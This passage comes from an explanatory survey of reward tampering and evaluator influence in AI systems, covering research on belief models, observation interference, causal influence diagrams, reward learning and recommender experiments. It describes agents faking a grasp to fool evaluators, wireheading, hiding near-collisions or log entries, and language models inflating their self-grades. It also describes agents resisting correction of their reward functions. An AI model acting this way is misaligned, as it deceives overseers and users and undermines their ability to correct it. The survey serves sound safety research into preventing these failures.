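Here $M$ is $\mathbf B$ restricted to the returns that a reward function can produce, and $Q$ is a polynomial of degree 5. The first quantity inside $Q$ grows without limit as a case approaches ambiguity. In the NumPy example, a system that assumes a trust of 0.45 when the true value is 0.5 infers that success is worth 5.6 points instead of 5. If it assumes 0.05 when the true value is 0.1, it infers 10 points. The error in trust is the same, but the ambiguous log contains much less information about success in the second case.

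### Beliefs about features

A larger obstacle is the size of $\mathbf B$. It requires a probability for every run that might explain what the person saw, and nobody forms such detailed beliefs about, say, a coding assistant's work on thousands of files. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, meaning the broad properties of a run that a person cares about. A run $\xi$ has actual feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, and after observations $o$ the person believes in strengths $\epsilon(o)$. If $R_\Omega$ lists how much they value each feature, then

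$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R_\Omega \rangle, \qquad G_{obs}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R_\Omega \rangle,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying each strength by its value and adding up.

Suppose an evaluator gives a robot 8 points for holding an object and 2 for moving smoothly. In one clip, the robot moves jerkily and places its gripper in front of the object. The evaluator thinks it is holding the object and gives it 8 points. Standard RLHF attributes those points to the misleading pose. A system with an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs attributes them to holding the object, so the pose gets no reward. In another clip, the robot seems both to hold the object and to move smoothly, and the evaluator gives it 10 points. The system can then infer that smooth movement is worth 2.

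If the evaluator always believed that the two features occurred together, the system would learn only that their values add up to 10. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity. A model is complete if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations span (in the linear algebra sense) the feature combinations that can occur.

The feature model also covers people who see everything but can't judge it. Someone may read every line of a proposed mathematical proof and wrongly believe it is correct. Showing them more of the agent's work would not help, but accounting for this mistake when learning the reward might.

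Since nobody has a complete list of the features that a person uses, Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model. A belief model covers the true one if it can represent every return function that the true model allows, along with the feedback that goes with it. A covering model that is also complete can replace the true one. For example, a model might distinguish holding with the left side of the gripper from holding with the right, while the person thinks only of holding. The model can represent the person's values by giving both features the same reward. But unless the two rewards are constrained to match, the system will also need feedback that separates them. Adding features therefore helps a model cover the person's beliefs but can make completeness harder to achieve.

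Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of foundation models, the large networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. They offer this as a preliminary proposal for later experiments, based on sparse autoencoders, which translate such representations into concepts that people understand. The belief model would have to predict the evaluator's mistakes as well as their correct judgements. A model that correctly detected the empty gripper but predicted that the evaluator had noticed it too would again credit the 8 points to the misleading pose.

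### When the evaluator has a hidden state

Lang and colleagues model a stateless evaluator, who always judges the same observations the same way. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024), the evaluator's choices instead depend on an unobserved reward-state that changes over time according to its own dynamics. Lang and colleagues compare this state to a person's emotions.

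For example, a user might give each of a chatbot's ten answers 5 points, for a total of 50. If the chatbot replaces the first answer with a compliment, the user stays in a good mood and gives the other nine answers 7 points each, for a total of 63. The user knows exactly how good every answer was. The compliment raises the scores by changing the user's mood, which is a hidden reward-state, whereas it could raise a stateless evaluator's scores only by changing what the evaluator believed had happened. Even a perfect model of this user's factual beliefs would therefore not explain the higher scores.

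Over- and underestimation are also harder to define for such a user, because both are measured against a fixed true return. If the answers are still worth 5 points each, the cheerful user overestimates nine of them by 2 points. But if people get more out of an answer when they are in a good mood, 7 may be the right score. Someone would have to decide which mood to use as the standard, as with the different versions of Alice or Bob.

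### An assistant that shares the person's goal

In all these cases the agent maximises someone's evaluation of its work. An agent that cared only about the outcome would gain nothing from a better-looking log in itself, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that it might still have reasons to hide things.

In an assistance game, an AI assistant shares a person's reward function but has to learn what it is. In the version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, both the assistant and the person see the whole state of the world. Emmons and colleagues study games in which each may see only part of it.

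Such an assistant often reveals what an agent trained with RLHF would hide. In one game, it installs CUDA on a remote machine that has logging switched off, with a 50% chance of success. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected score of −0.5, so the person does nothing and earns 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful install and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log also shows its failures.

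Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if deleting or scrambling parts of it could produce the other, but not the reverse. For instance, a full log is more informative than the same log with the error messages deleted.

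An assistant may interfere with what a user sees in order to pass on something that only it knows. Suppose a user asks which versions of CUDA they can install, and the list has four entries. Only one is compatible with the rest of their software, and only the assistant knows which. Guessing from the full list, the user picks the right one a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions from the list, the user always gets a working installation. The assistant has no other way to tell the user in this game, so every optimal solution hides entries.

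The assistant has no such reason to interfere if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. The person could then take a fuller signal, ignore the extra information and do just as well, so there is always an optimal solution without interference. The user of the CUDA list can't do this, because they don't know which entries to ignore. The assistant also doesn't need to interfere if it can send messages that the user understands and can read without effort. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real messages always meet these conditions.

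Whether the shortened list contains less information depends on what the user knows. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from one entry than from four. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, assuming that the person knows the policy. They prove that at least one optimal pair of policies always has no interference in this sense.

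The assistant can also interfere to find out what the person wants. In another game, a user picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant later picks one on the user's behalf. The user strongly prefers one type of computer, built around either graphics processors or ordinary processors, and slightly prefers one brand of ordinary processor. Sometimes both computers on offer have ordinary processors. The right choice is worth 1 point when the user picks and 10 points when the assistant picks later.

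If the assistant shows these two computers as they are, the user picks their favourite brand and earns 1 point. This choice reveals nothing about the user's stronger preference, which matters later, so the assistant must guess and earns 5 points on average if both preferences are equally common. If it falsely labels one of the computers as a graphics machine, the user's choice reveals the stronger preference. The user then gets their favourite brand only half the time, but the assistant makes the right choice later, and the expected total rises from 6 to 10.5.

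The false label is unnecessary if the person and the assistant can exchange messages, or if they have agreed on a code, such as picking the first computer to indicate a preference for graphics machines. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code an implausible way for people to behave. They note that asking would work for a single decision but could become a burden if the assistant had to ask before many decisions.

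Human error can give an assistant a reason to interfere even when neither it nor the person has private information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a short page that identifies the better setting or a full page that also gives its exact value. The person tends to pick the better setting but makes mistakes, choosing a setting with expected value $v$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta v)$.

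With the short page, the better setting has an expected value of 4. At $\beta = 1$, the person picks it 98% of the time and earns

$$4 \times \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 1} \approx 3.93.$$

With the full page, they pick it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average value of 3.86. The short page is slightly better because the person can't tell from it when little is at stake, and they make the most mistakes when they know that little is at stake.

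| $\beta$ (higher means fewer mistakes) | Short page | Full page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

The full page is better for a person who chooses almost at random, because knowing that 7 points are at stake makes them noticeably more accurate. A person who never made mistakes would earn 4 points with either page, so there would be no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues describe the full page as harder to understand, but the formula doesn't include length or difficulty. The result depends entirely on the assumption that someone who knows which setting is better will still pick the wrong one more often when the difference is small. The study didn't test this assumption on people.

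Hiding information also has a drawback when the person knows things that the assistant doesn't. Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for each product. The assistant sees the second number for some of them and can hide products. When the assistant saw none of the second numbers, every product it hid lowered the average score. As it saw more of them, it was worth hiding more products, up to a point. When it saw two of the second numbers and the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which left the choice to the assistant.

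A user who notices that a list is shorter than expected can't easily tell whether the assistant removed entries to help them or to make its own work look better. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a future system could notify users when it hides something and let them override it. In the game with the CUDA list, the assistant could leave the full list in place and mark the incompatible versions, which would give the user all the information they needed.

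## When influencing the person is reward tampering

A robot can raise its reward by explaining its movements to a nervous user, by hiding its near-collisions, or by posing its gripper in front of an evaluator's camera. Each of these changes what a person thinks, but some may not be problems at all, and the others are problems for different reasons. Everitt and colleagues don't count it as reward tampering when an agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without interfering with the process that produces the reward. They draw an agent's situation as a causal influence diagram to find where the agent has a reason to interfere.

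### Reading a causal influence diagram

Such a diagram consists of nodes and arrows, with no loops. A square node is a decision by the agent, a diamond is a reward, and a round node is anything else that can vary, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means that one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. In the diagram of an MDP, solid arrows run from each state and action to the next state, and from each state to its reward.

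An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn increases its reward. Influencing a variable $X$ can be such a goal only if a directed path leads from a decision through $X$ to a reward:

$$A \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to R.$$

A delivery robot's action affects its position, which affects its reward, so there is a path from the action to the reward through the position. The weather may also affect the reward, but no arrow leads from the robot's action to the weather, so changing the weather can't be an instrumental goal.

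A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that an agent has one. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that without such a path, no model that fits the diagram gives the agent a reason to control $X$. If there is a path, at least one model does. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves this by constructing a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is zero. The reward is 1 if the agent chooses 1, and it would drop to 0 if something forced $X$ to 0. But another model with the same arrows might have a reward that doesn't depend on $X$, since an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another.

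A path also doesn't show what an agent is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which exists if optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling a variable. Both require the same kind of path, and both are narrower than the influence incentive of Carroll and colleagues, which includes side effects.

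The diagrams also support a second rule, which matters for some of the remedies below. If every path from a variable to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative, because the variable affects the reward only by informing those actions. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens before looking for a tool so that it can see more clearly.

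### Tampering with the function, the feedback and the inputs

Everitt and colleagues define the kinds of tampering in their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the intended reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. In one version, two tiles on the floor hold the settings of the implemented function,

$$R_t = \Theta_{diamond,t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{rock,t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

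Each setting is 1 or −1 and flips when the agent stands on its tile. The settings at first reward rocks instead of diamonds by mistake. A user on another tile corrects them when the agent passes. The designer assumes that the agent won't walk around the user or step on the tiles with the settings.

A standard agent gets the most reward by making both settings 1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would receive 3 points per step, while the intended reward would be −1. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. The agent changes the implemented reward function by breaking a condition under which the designer expected that function to match the intended one.

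Stepping on the tiles corresponds to rewriting the reward function's program, which many researchers call wireheading. The name recalls a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains and forgot to eat. Walking around the user is closer to feedback tampering, in which the agent interferes with the information that people use to train or update the reward function. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes feedback tampering as influencing the users who train a learned reward model, and lists it separately from wireheading and input tampering.

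Input tampering gives the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the function counts the diamonds in the agent's camera image, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its lens. It receives the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with pictures and walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relationship between the relevant features of the task and the function's input beyond the range the designer intended. An agent that turns its head changes what the camera shows, but this isn't input tampering because a designer would expect it. Putting a picture in front of the lens counts as input tampering because the image no longer depends on where the diamonds are, even though the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it.

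This problem goes back to a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave an agent a "delusion box", a device that all its observations pass through and that the agent can program. If the reward is part of the observations, the agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. At first it may not know whether there is such a box. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would get in a world with a box if it didn't use it. Using the box is then worth more than $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would do perfectly in a world without a box. So the agent will start using the box at the latest when

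$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that would otherwise average a reward of 0.5 switches to using the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that would average 0.9 switches by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek a goal defined by their observations, or that try to predict their observations correctly, would also use the box. An agent that sought only knowledge wouldn't use the box all the time, because the box hides the part of the world that the agent has most to learn from.

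A reward-seeking agent can fake its reward without corrupting its other observations. Everitt and colleagues note that input tampering is less attractive when the agent and the reward function use the same observations, because the agent needs accurate ones to act well. This disincentive can disappear with a human evaluator, who may rely on different observations from the agent's. For example, a robot can make its empty gripper appear to hold an object on the evaluator's camera while its own sensors still detect that the gripper is empty.

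*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes the problem as a POMDP in which the implemented reward $\tilde R(o)$ depends on an observation and the intended reward $R^*(s)$ on the hidden state. It derives conditions under which manipulating the measurement beats doing the task, and tests language models that grade their own work. The models inflated their grades when the grades affected their reward. They graded themselves in every condition, which suggests that control over the reward was a cause of the inflation. The models didn't have to fool another person or model, so the test doesn't show how well they would deceive an evaluator.

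### Three routes through the same diagram

In the robot model of Tsoi and colleagues, the robot's action affects its reward through both the task state and the person's mental state. A working robot can't use trust itself as an input, so its reward has to use cues such as nods. The full diagram therefore also needs nodes for the cues, how they reflect the mental state, and the settings of the reward function. It then has three paths from action to reward besides the one through the task state.

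| Route | Path in the diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change the person | Action → mental state → cues → reward | Explain a movement, or hide a near-collision |
| Fake the cues | Action → link between mental state and cues → cues → reward | Play a chime at which most people nod |
| Alter the function | Action → settings of the function → reward | Raise the weight on trust from 1 to 10 |

The third route is closed in the model of Tsoi and colleagues, because its reward function is fixed.

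Playing the chime is input tampering, because a nod then no longer indicates trust. Raising the weight is function tampering. Changing the person is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the person's mind is the quantity being measured, the instrument that measures it, or the standard used to judge it.

If the designer wants the robot to raise the user's trust, explaining a movement is part of the task rather than tampering. By these definitions, hiding a near-collision isn't tampering either, because the user's trust has really risen and the cues reflect it accurately. If the designer wanted only deserved trust, the robot is exploiting a wrong reward function. Classifying the behaviour this way helps the designer decide what to repair, though it may seem too kind to a robot that conceals a danger. Protecting the function from interference wouldn't change the robot's behaviour,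 but rewarding something other than trust might.

Misleading a person is reward tampering when that person is evaluating the agent. The evaluator's mind is then part of the link between the task and the reward, and a robot that adopts a misleading pose breaks that link. If each rating goes directly to the agent as its reward, this is input tampering. If the ratings train a reward model, as in RLHF, it is feedback tampering, and the error stays in the model after the evaluator stops rating. An agent can also influence an evaluator legitimately. For example, a robot that opens its gripper towards the camera to show that it has dropped the object changes the evaluator's mind in a way that makes the rating more accurate.

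When the person's preferences are the standard, their mental state plays the role of the reward function's settings, so changing the person changes the function. Whether Alice's assistant tampered by soothing her then depends on the conditions under which the designer meant her later preferences to count. A designer who wants to serve Alice as she was when she asked for help would rule out soothing her into giving up, but one who wants to follow her preferences however they change may not have set any condition that the assistant could break.

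Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP isn't enough to identify tampering, because someone first has to say which part of the environment is the reward function and what the designer assumed about it. Defining tampering as "inappropriate" influence therefore leaves a lot for the designer to decide, especially when the reward function is partly inside a person.

### Letting the present function score the future

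At step $k$, a standard agent chooses its action to maximise $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where the function in force at each later step scores that step. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed maximising

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

instead, so that the function in force now scores the whole future. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. The agent gains nothing by setting a later function to its maximum, because the later function doesn't score the present plan.

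The later function will still determine what the agent does later, and the agent can either plan for this change or ignore it. Suppose the recommender from the earlier example has ten steps, and the person's friends will give them a taste for provocative items after the second step. The recommender can prevent this by showing a dull warning on the first step. The person would score the warning 0 and an ordinary item 1.

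A recommender that plans for the change predicts that it will show provocative items from the third step onwards. The original person scores those at −3 each, so the total is $2 - 24 = -22$ without the warning and 9 with it, and the recommender shows the warning. A recommender that ignores the change calculates as though it would keep showing ordinary items, which gives 10 points without the warning and 9 with it. So it doesn't interfere with the friends, and it switches to provocative items once the person's tastes have changed.

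In the grid, an agent that plans for changes to its reward function avoids both the user and the settings tiles, and keeps collecting rocks. This fits Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents will tend to preserve their reward functions so that their future actions serve their present goals. An agent that ignores changes neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. They also cite analyses suggesting that the choice of learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results, without the designer noticing. Q-learning, which values each action as if the best known actions will follow, may naturally ignore changes. Some variants of SARSA, which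 learns from the actions that actually follow, may naturally plan for them.

Their result for agents that ignore changes to the reward function requires the function to be private, meaning that its settings don't affect the world directly. It also requires rewards to depend on the state and not on the later settings. Both assumptions are reasonable for numbers in a robot's memory, but they can fail when the settings are a person's preferences. The first can fail because people act on what they want. If Alice stops caring about her health, she will buy fast food herself, so an assistant that serves her present preferences has a reason to preserve them, even if it ignores future changes to its own objective. This brings back the lock-in described earlier. The second can fail because people care about what they will come to want, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse her later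 requests.

This remedy scores plans with the present weight, so a robot rewarded for trust no longer has a reason to raise the weight from 1 to 10. The remedy doesn't reduce the reward for winning trust, whether honestly or dishonestly, or for playing the chime.

### Learning a reward beyond the agent's reach

A designer can also treat the intended reward function as a fact that the agent has to discover. In one version, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward without ever observing it, using what people say and do as evidence about it. In the diagram, these data affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. By the second rule above, and under assumptions like those for current-function optimisation, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward.

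For example, suppose a chatbot considers it equally likely that a user prefers short or long answers, and the intended reward is 1 for each answer of the right length. If it asks the user plainly, it learns the preference and gets a reward of 1 every time. If it flatters the user until they praise whatever it writes, the praise contains no information about the preference, and its reward averages 0.5. A direct learner would therefore ask, while a chatbot whose reward was the praise itself would flatter the user. In the grid, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

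This only works if the agent correctly interprets what people say. Since it never observes the intended reward, it can't learn from experience how people's answers relate to that reward, so the designer has to supply this part of the model. One suggestion is to assume that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, but this assumption doesn't hold for the answers of someone the agent has manipulated. An agent seeking better information can also go too far. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user.

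The other version uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. In the grid, under the safe policy, the agent goes to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Because the agent can predict this from how users normally update the function, the designer doesn't have to specify what manipulated answers mean. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

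Both versions protect an intended reward that the agent's actions can't change. If that reward is for high trust, the agent learns this and tries to raise trust, so it can still increase its reward by influencing the person. If the person's own preferences define the reward, the counterfactual version follows the preferences they would have had under the safe policy. This resembles natural-shifts reward and depends on the baseline in the same way.

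### Rewarding the agent's belief

In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's belief about the hidden state rather than from its raw observations. The table shows the effect of this for the robot with the chime, comparing a reward of 1 for each nod with a reward equal to the probability that the robot gives to high trust. Unlike the faulty model in the earlier example, this robot's model includes the fact that 80% of users nod at the chime whatever they think of the robot.

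| Action | Average reward for nods | Average reward for belief in high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Explain and chime | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Rush | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rush and chime | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Rush and conceal near-collisions | 0.67 | 0.74 |

If the robot is rewarded for nods, the chime is the best thing it can add to any action, and it makes rushing as good as explaining. The chime adds nothing when the reward is for belief, because this robot's model is correct and it can't raise its average belief in the user's trust without raising the trust. But that leaves the robot with as much reason as ever to change the person. Concealing its near-collisions earns the same 0.74 as explaining, and the robot can do the task faster while concealing them.

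The remedy does more if the reward depends on a belief about the task. Suppose the robot is rewarded for believing that it has kept a safe distance. Its own sensors have recorded the near-collision, so hiding it from the user doesn't increase the reward. Rewarding the robot for believing that it is holding the object would likewise remove its reason to mislead the evaluator. When the person is only an instrument, a belief-based reward can stop the agent from increasing its reward through the person as well as through the cues. But the designer then has to define success in terms of the task, and designers often use human feedback because they can't do that.

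Everitt and colleagues add two conditions. The observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent is making progress, and the reward function must interpret the agent's belief correctly. The second condition is hard to meet if the belief is the internal state of a neural network, because another network might represent the same belief differently, and the reward function would then interpret it incorrectly.

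A belief-based reward also creates a new way to tamper. If a later version of the robot's predictive model will compute the robot's beliefs, the robot could gain by changing that model so that it always predicts high trust. As with the reward function, the solution is to score plans with the present model. An agent that plans for later changes to the model may want to preserve the present one, while an agent that ignores those changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model.

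The approach still requires the model to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* treats this difficulty as minor because an agent with an inaccurate model would fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair reply for gross errors, but a robot could misjudge why people nod and still navigate well, so the error might last long enough for training to exploit it.

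Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on the full history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function could in principle give reward only while the agent follows that policy. But a designer who knew the policy would hardly need reinforcement learning. A more practical function might give no reward for trust gained after a near-collision that the robot failed to mention, if the designer anticipated this.

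### Learning what to want while acting

The remedies based on learning draw on a more general analysis of agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who asks one parent which career to choose and adopts the answer. The banker's reward function, $R_B$, gives 10 points and the doctor's, $R_D$, gives 1, because succeeding as a banker is easier. The kind of learning involved depends on how the parents would answer.

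| What the child knows about the parents | Average function after asking the mother | After asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
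| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average of the reward functions it will learn. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with an incentive for feedback tampering. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent is only discovering something that the world has already settled. Formally, there must be a probability $P(R \mid \mu)$ of each reward function in each possible world $\mu$, such that after any complete history $h$ of actions and observations,

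$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

When parents agree, their shared answer can serve as that settled fact. When they may disagree, no such fact fits the child's way of learning. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of $R_B$, and a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of $R_D$, so both rewards would have to be right in the same world.

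Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging the formula over the histories a policy might produce gives $\sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)P(\mu)$, which doesn't depend on the policy. For the same reason, the prosecutor couldn't raise the average belief of a judge who knew her policy.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and earns a point if white wins, or plays black and earns a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because it then earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning.

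Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, over a large enough set of possible worlds, there is an uninfluenceable process that produces the same average reward function after every complete history, so the two have the same optimal behaviour. For the child facing four equally likely pairs of answers, the matching uninfluenceable process assigns $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ to the world where both parents say banker, and $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ to each world where they disagree. Hearing "banker" from either parent leaves one world of each kind, equally likely, and their average is $R_B$, as required. But no parent who says "banker" means that the child should lose points for doing well as a doctor, so equivalent behaviour doesn't show that the agent is learning what anyone wants.

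### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable learning can lead to stranger choices. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother loses 1 point under either reward function.

| | Scored by $R_B$ | Scored by $R_D$ | Scored by the function the child learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

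Asking the father is better by 1 point whichever career is right. The child asks the mother anyway, because her answer selects the reward function that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent never does it if the learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, there is always a relabelling of the reward functions that makes an optimal agent do it.

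The same thing can happen with a person's tastes. In an earlier example, seeing item B once raised a person's scores for items A and B from 1 and 0 to 10 and 5. Suppose an agent learns the person's scores at the end of ten steps and uses them to value all ten steps. Always showing A earns 10 points, while showing B once and A nine times earns 95, so the agent shows B. Yet both versions of the person would prefer to see A every time. Under the original scores, always showing A is worth 10 and showing B once is worth 9. Under the changed scores, the totals are 100 and 95.

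Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move loses the agent 0.1 points. An agent that asks neither parent gives each of the two reward functions a probability of one half. They compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose reward function is whatever it would have learned by going straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

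| How the parents would answer | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
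| They agree, on either with equal probability | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer that is already certain, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second case, the standard agent avoids both parents, because either answer would make the doctor's reward certain and remove the 50% chance of the banker's. A recommender could gain in the same way by never asking its users what they think of it.

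The counterfactual agent does best partly because its default policy leads to the parent whose answer defines the correct reward. If the designer had made going to the father the default, the learning would have been just as uninfluenceable, but the agent would have followed the father's advice. Uninfluenceability prevents the agent from choosing whose answer counts, but the designer still has to make that choice.

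Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual method with a reward function written in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the function that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change that function. If it is told to maximise the function that will be there an hour from now, it can write one itself. If it is told to maximise the function that would have been there had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope doesn't change which function it has to maximise.

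However, such an agent could be hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. To keep some of both advantages, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores possible changes to that process when it plans, so it has no reason to resist a user who replaces the process.

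Making a reward-learning process uninfluenceable or unriggable does not protect a person whose mental state is the quantity the agent maximises. If the reward is always the user's level of trust, the agent has nothing to learn about the reward function and cannot change it. The process is therefore both uninfluenceable and unriggable, but the agent still gains reward by hiding its near-collisions from the user. To remove that incentive, a designer has to reward something else, limit what the agent may do, or use a path-specific objective, which gives no credit for reward obtained by changing the user's mental state.

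## Experiments with recommenders and language models trained on users' reactions

The definition of an influence incentive concerns optimal policies, which training may never find. Several groups have therefore trained recommenders and language models on people's real or simulated reactions to see what the systems learn.

These experiments can show three effects. Training may produce output that pleases people, such as flattery, without misleading them about what the system has done. It may produce output that misleads them about the outcome, so that they approve of a wrong answer or a booking that doesn't exist. It may also cause a lasting change in their beliefs, tastes or habits. High ratings are enough to show that output pleases people. To show that it misleads them, researchers also need to know the right answer. To show a lasting change, they have to follow people over time and compare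 them with others who didn't use the system.

### Simulated readers

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a system trained only for immediate results could still learn to change its users. A news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning about its readers, but also by shifting their interests or driving away those who are hardest to predict. They call such changes, where a system's own behaviour alters the data it receives, auto-induced distributional shift.

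In one of the simplest tests by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, so each agent counted only its immediate reward and should have defected. With ordinary training, agents almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. A learner that had cooperated on the previous step had an extra point when the procedure compared rewards, which probably led the procedure to copy cooperators.

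Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ had the same problem without a population in three of five runs, where the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly compares defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5, with cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. Other parts of the training procedure can therefore favour actions that increase later rewards, even though a discount factor of 0 stops the agent from planning ahead.

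The group also simulated a news site. A small neural network chose the top article by predicting what each reader would click. Seeing an article increased that type of reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. In 20 runs with each method, population-based training made the network accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. When networks of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was lower.

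Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that if a learner changed its readers, the next learner would get the benefit. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well on the news site. They built the drift in readers' interests into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how far real readers drift. It does show that changing only the training method, and not the measure of success, can increase the drift.

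*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) used a recommender that took future reward into account. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and its reward was based on clicks. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side raised a user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This effect was based on studies in which exposure to opposing views made social media users more polarised, though the simulation greatly simplifies it.

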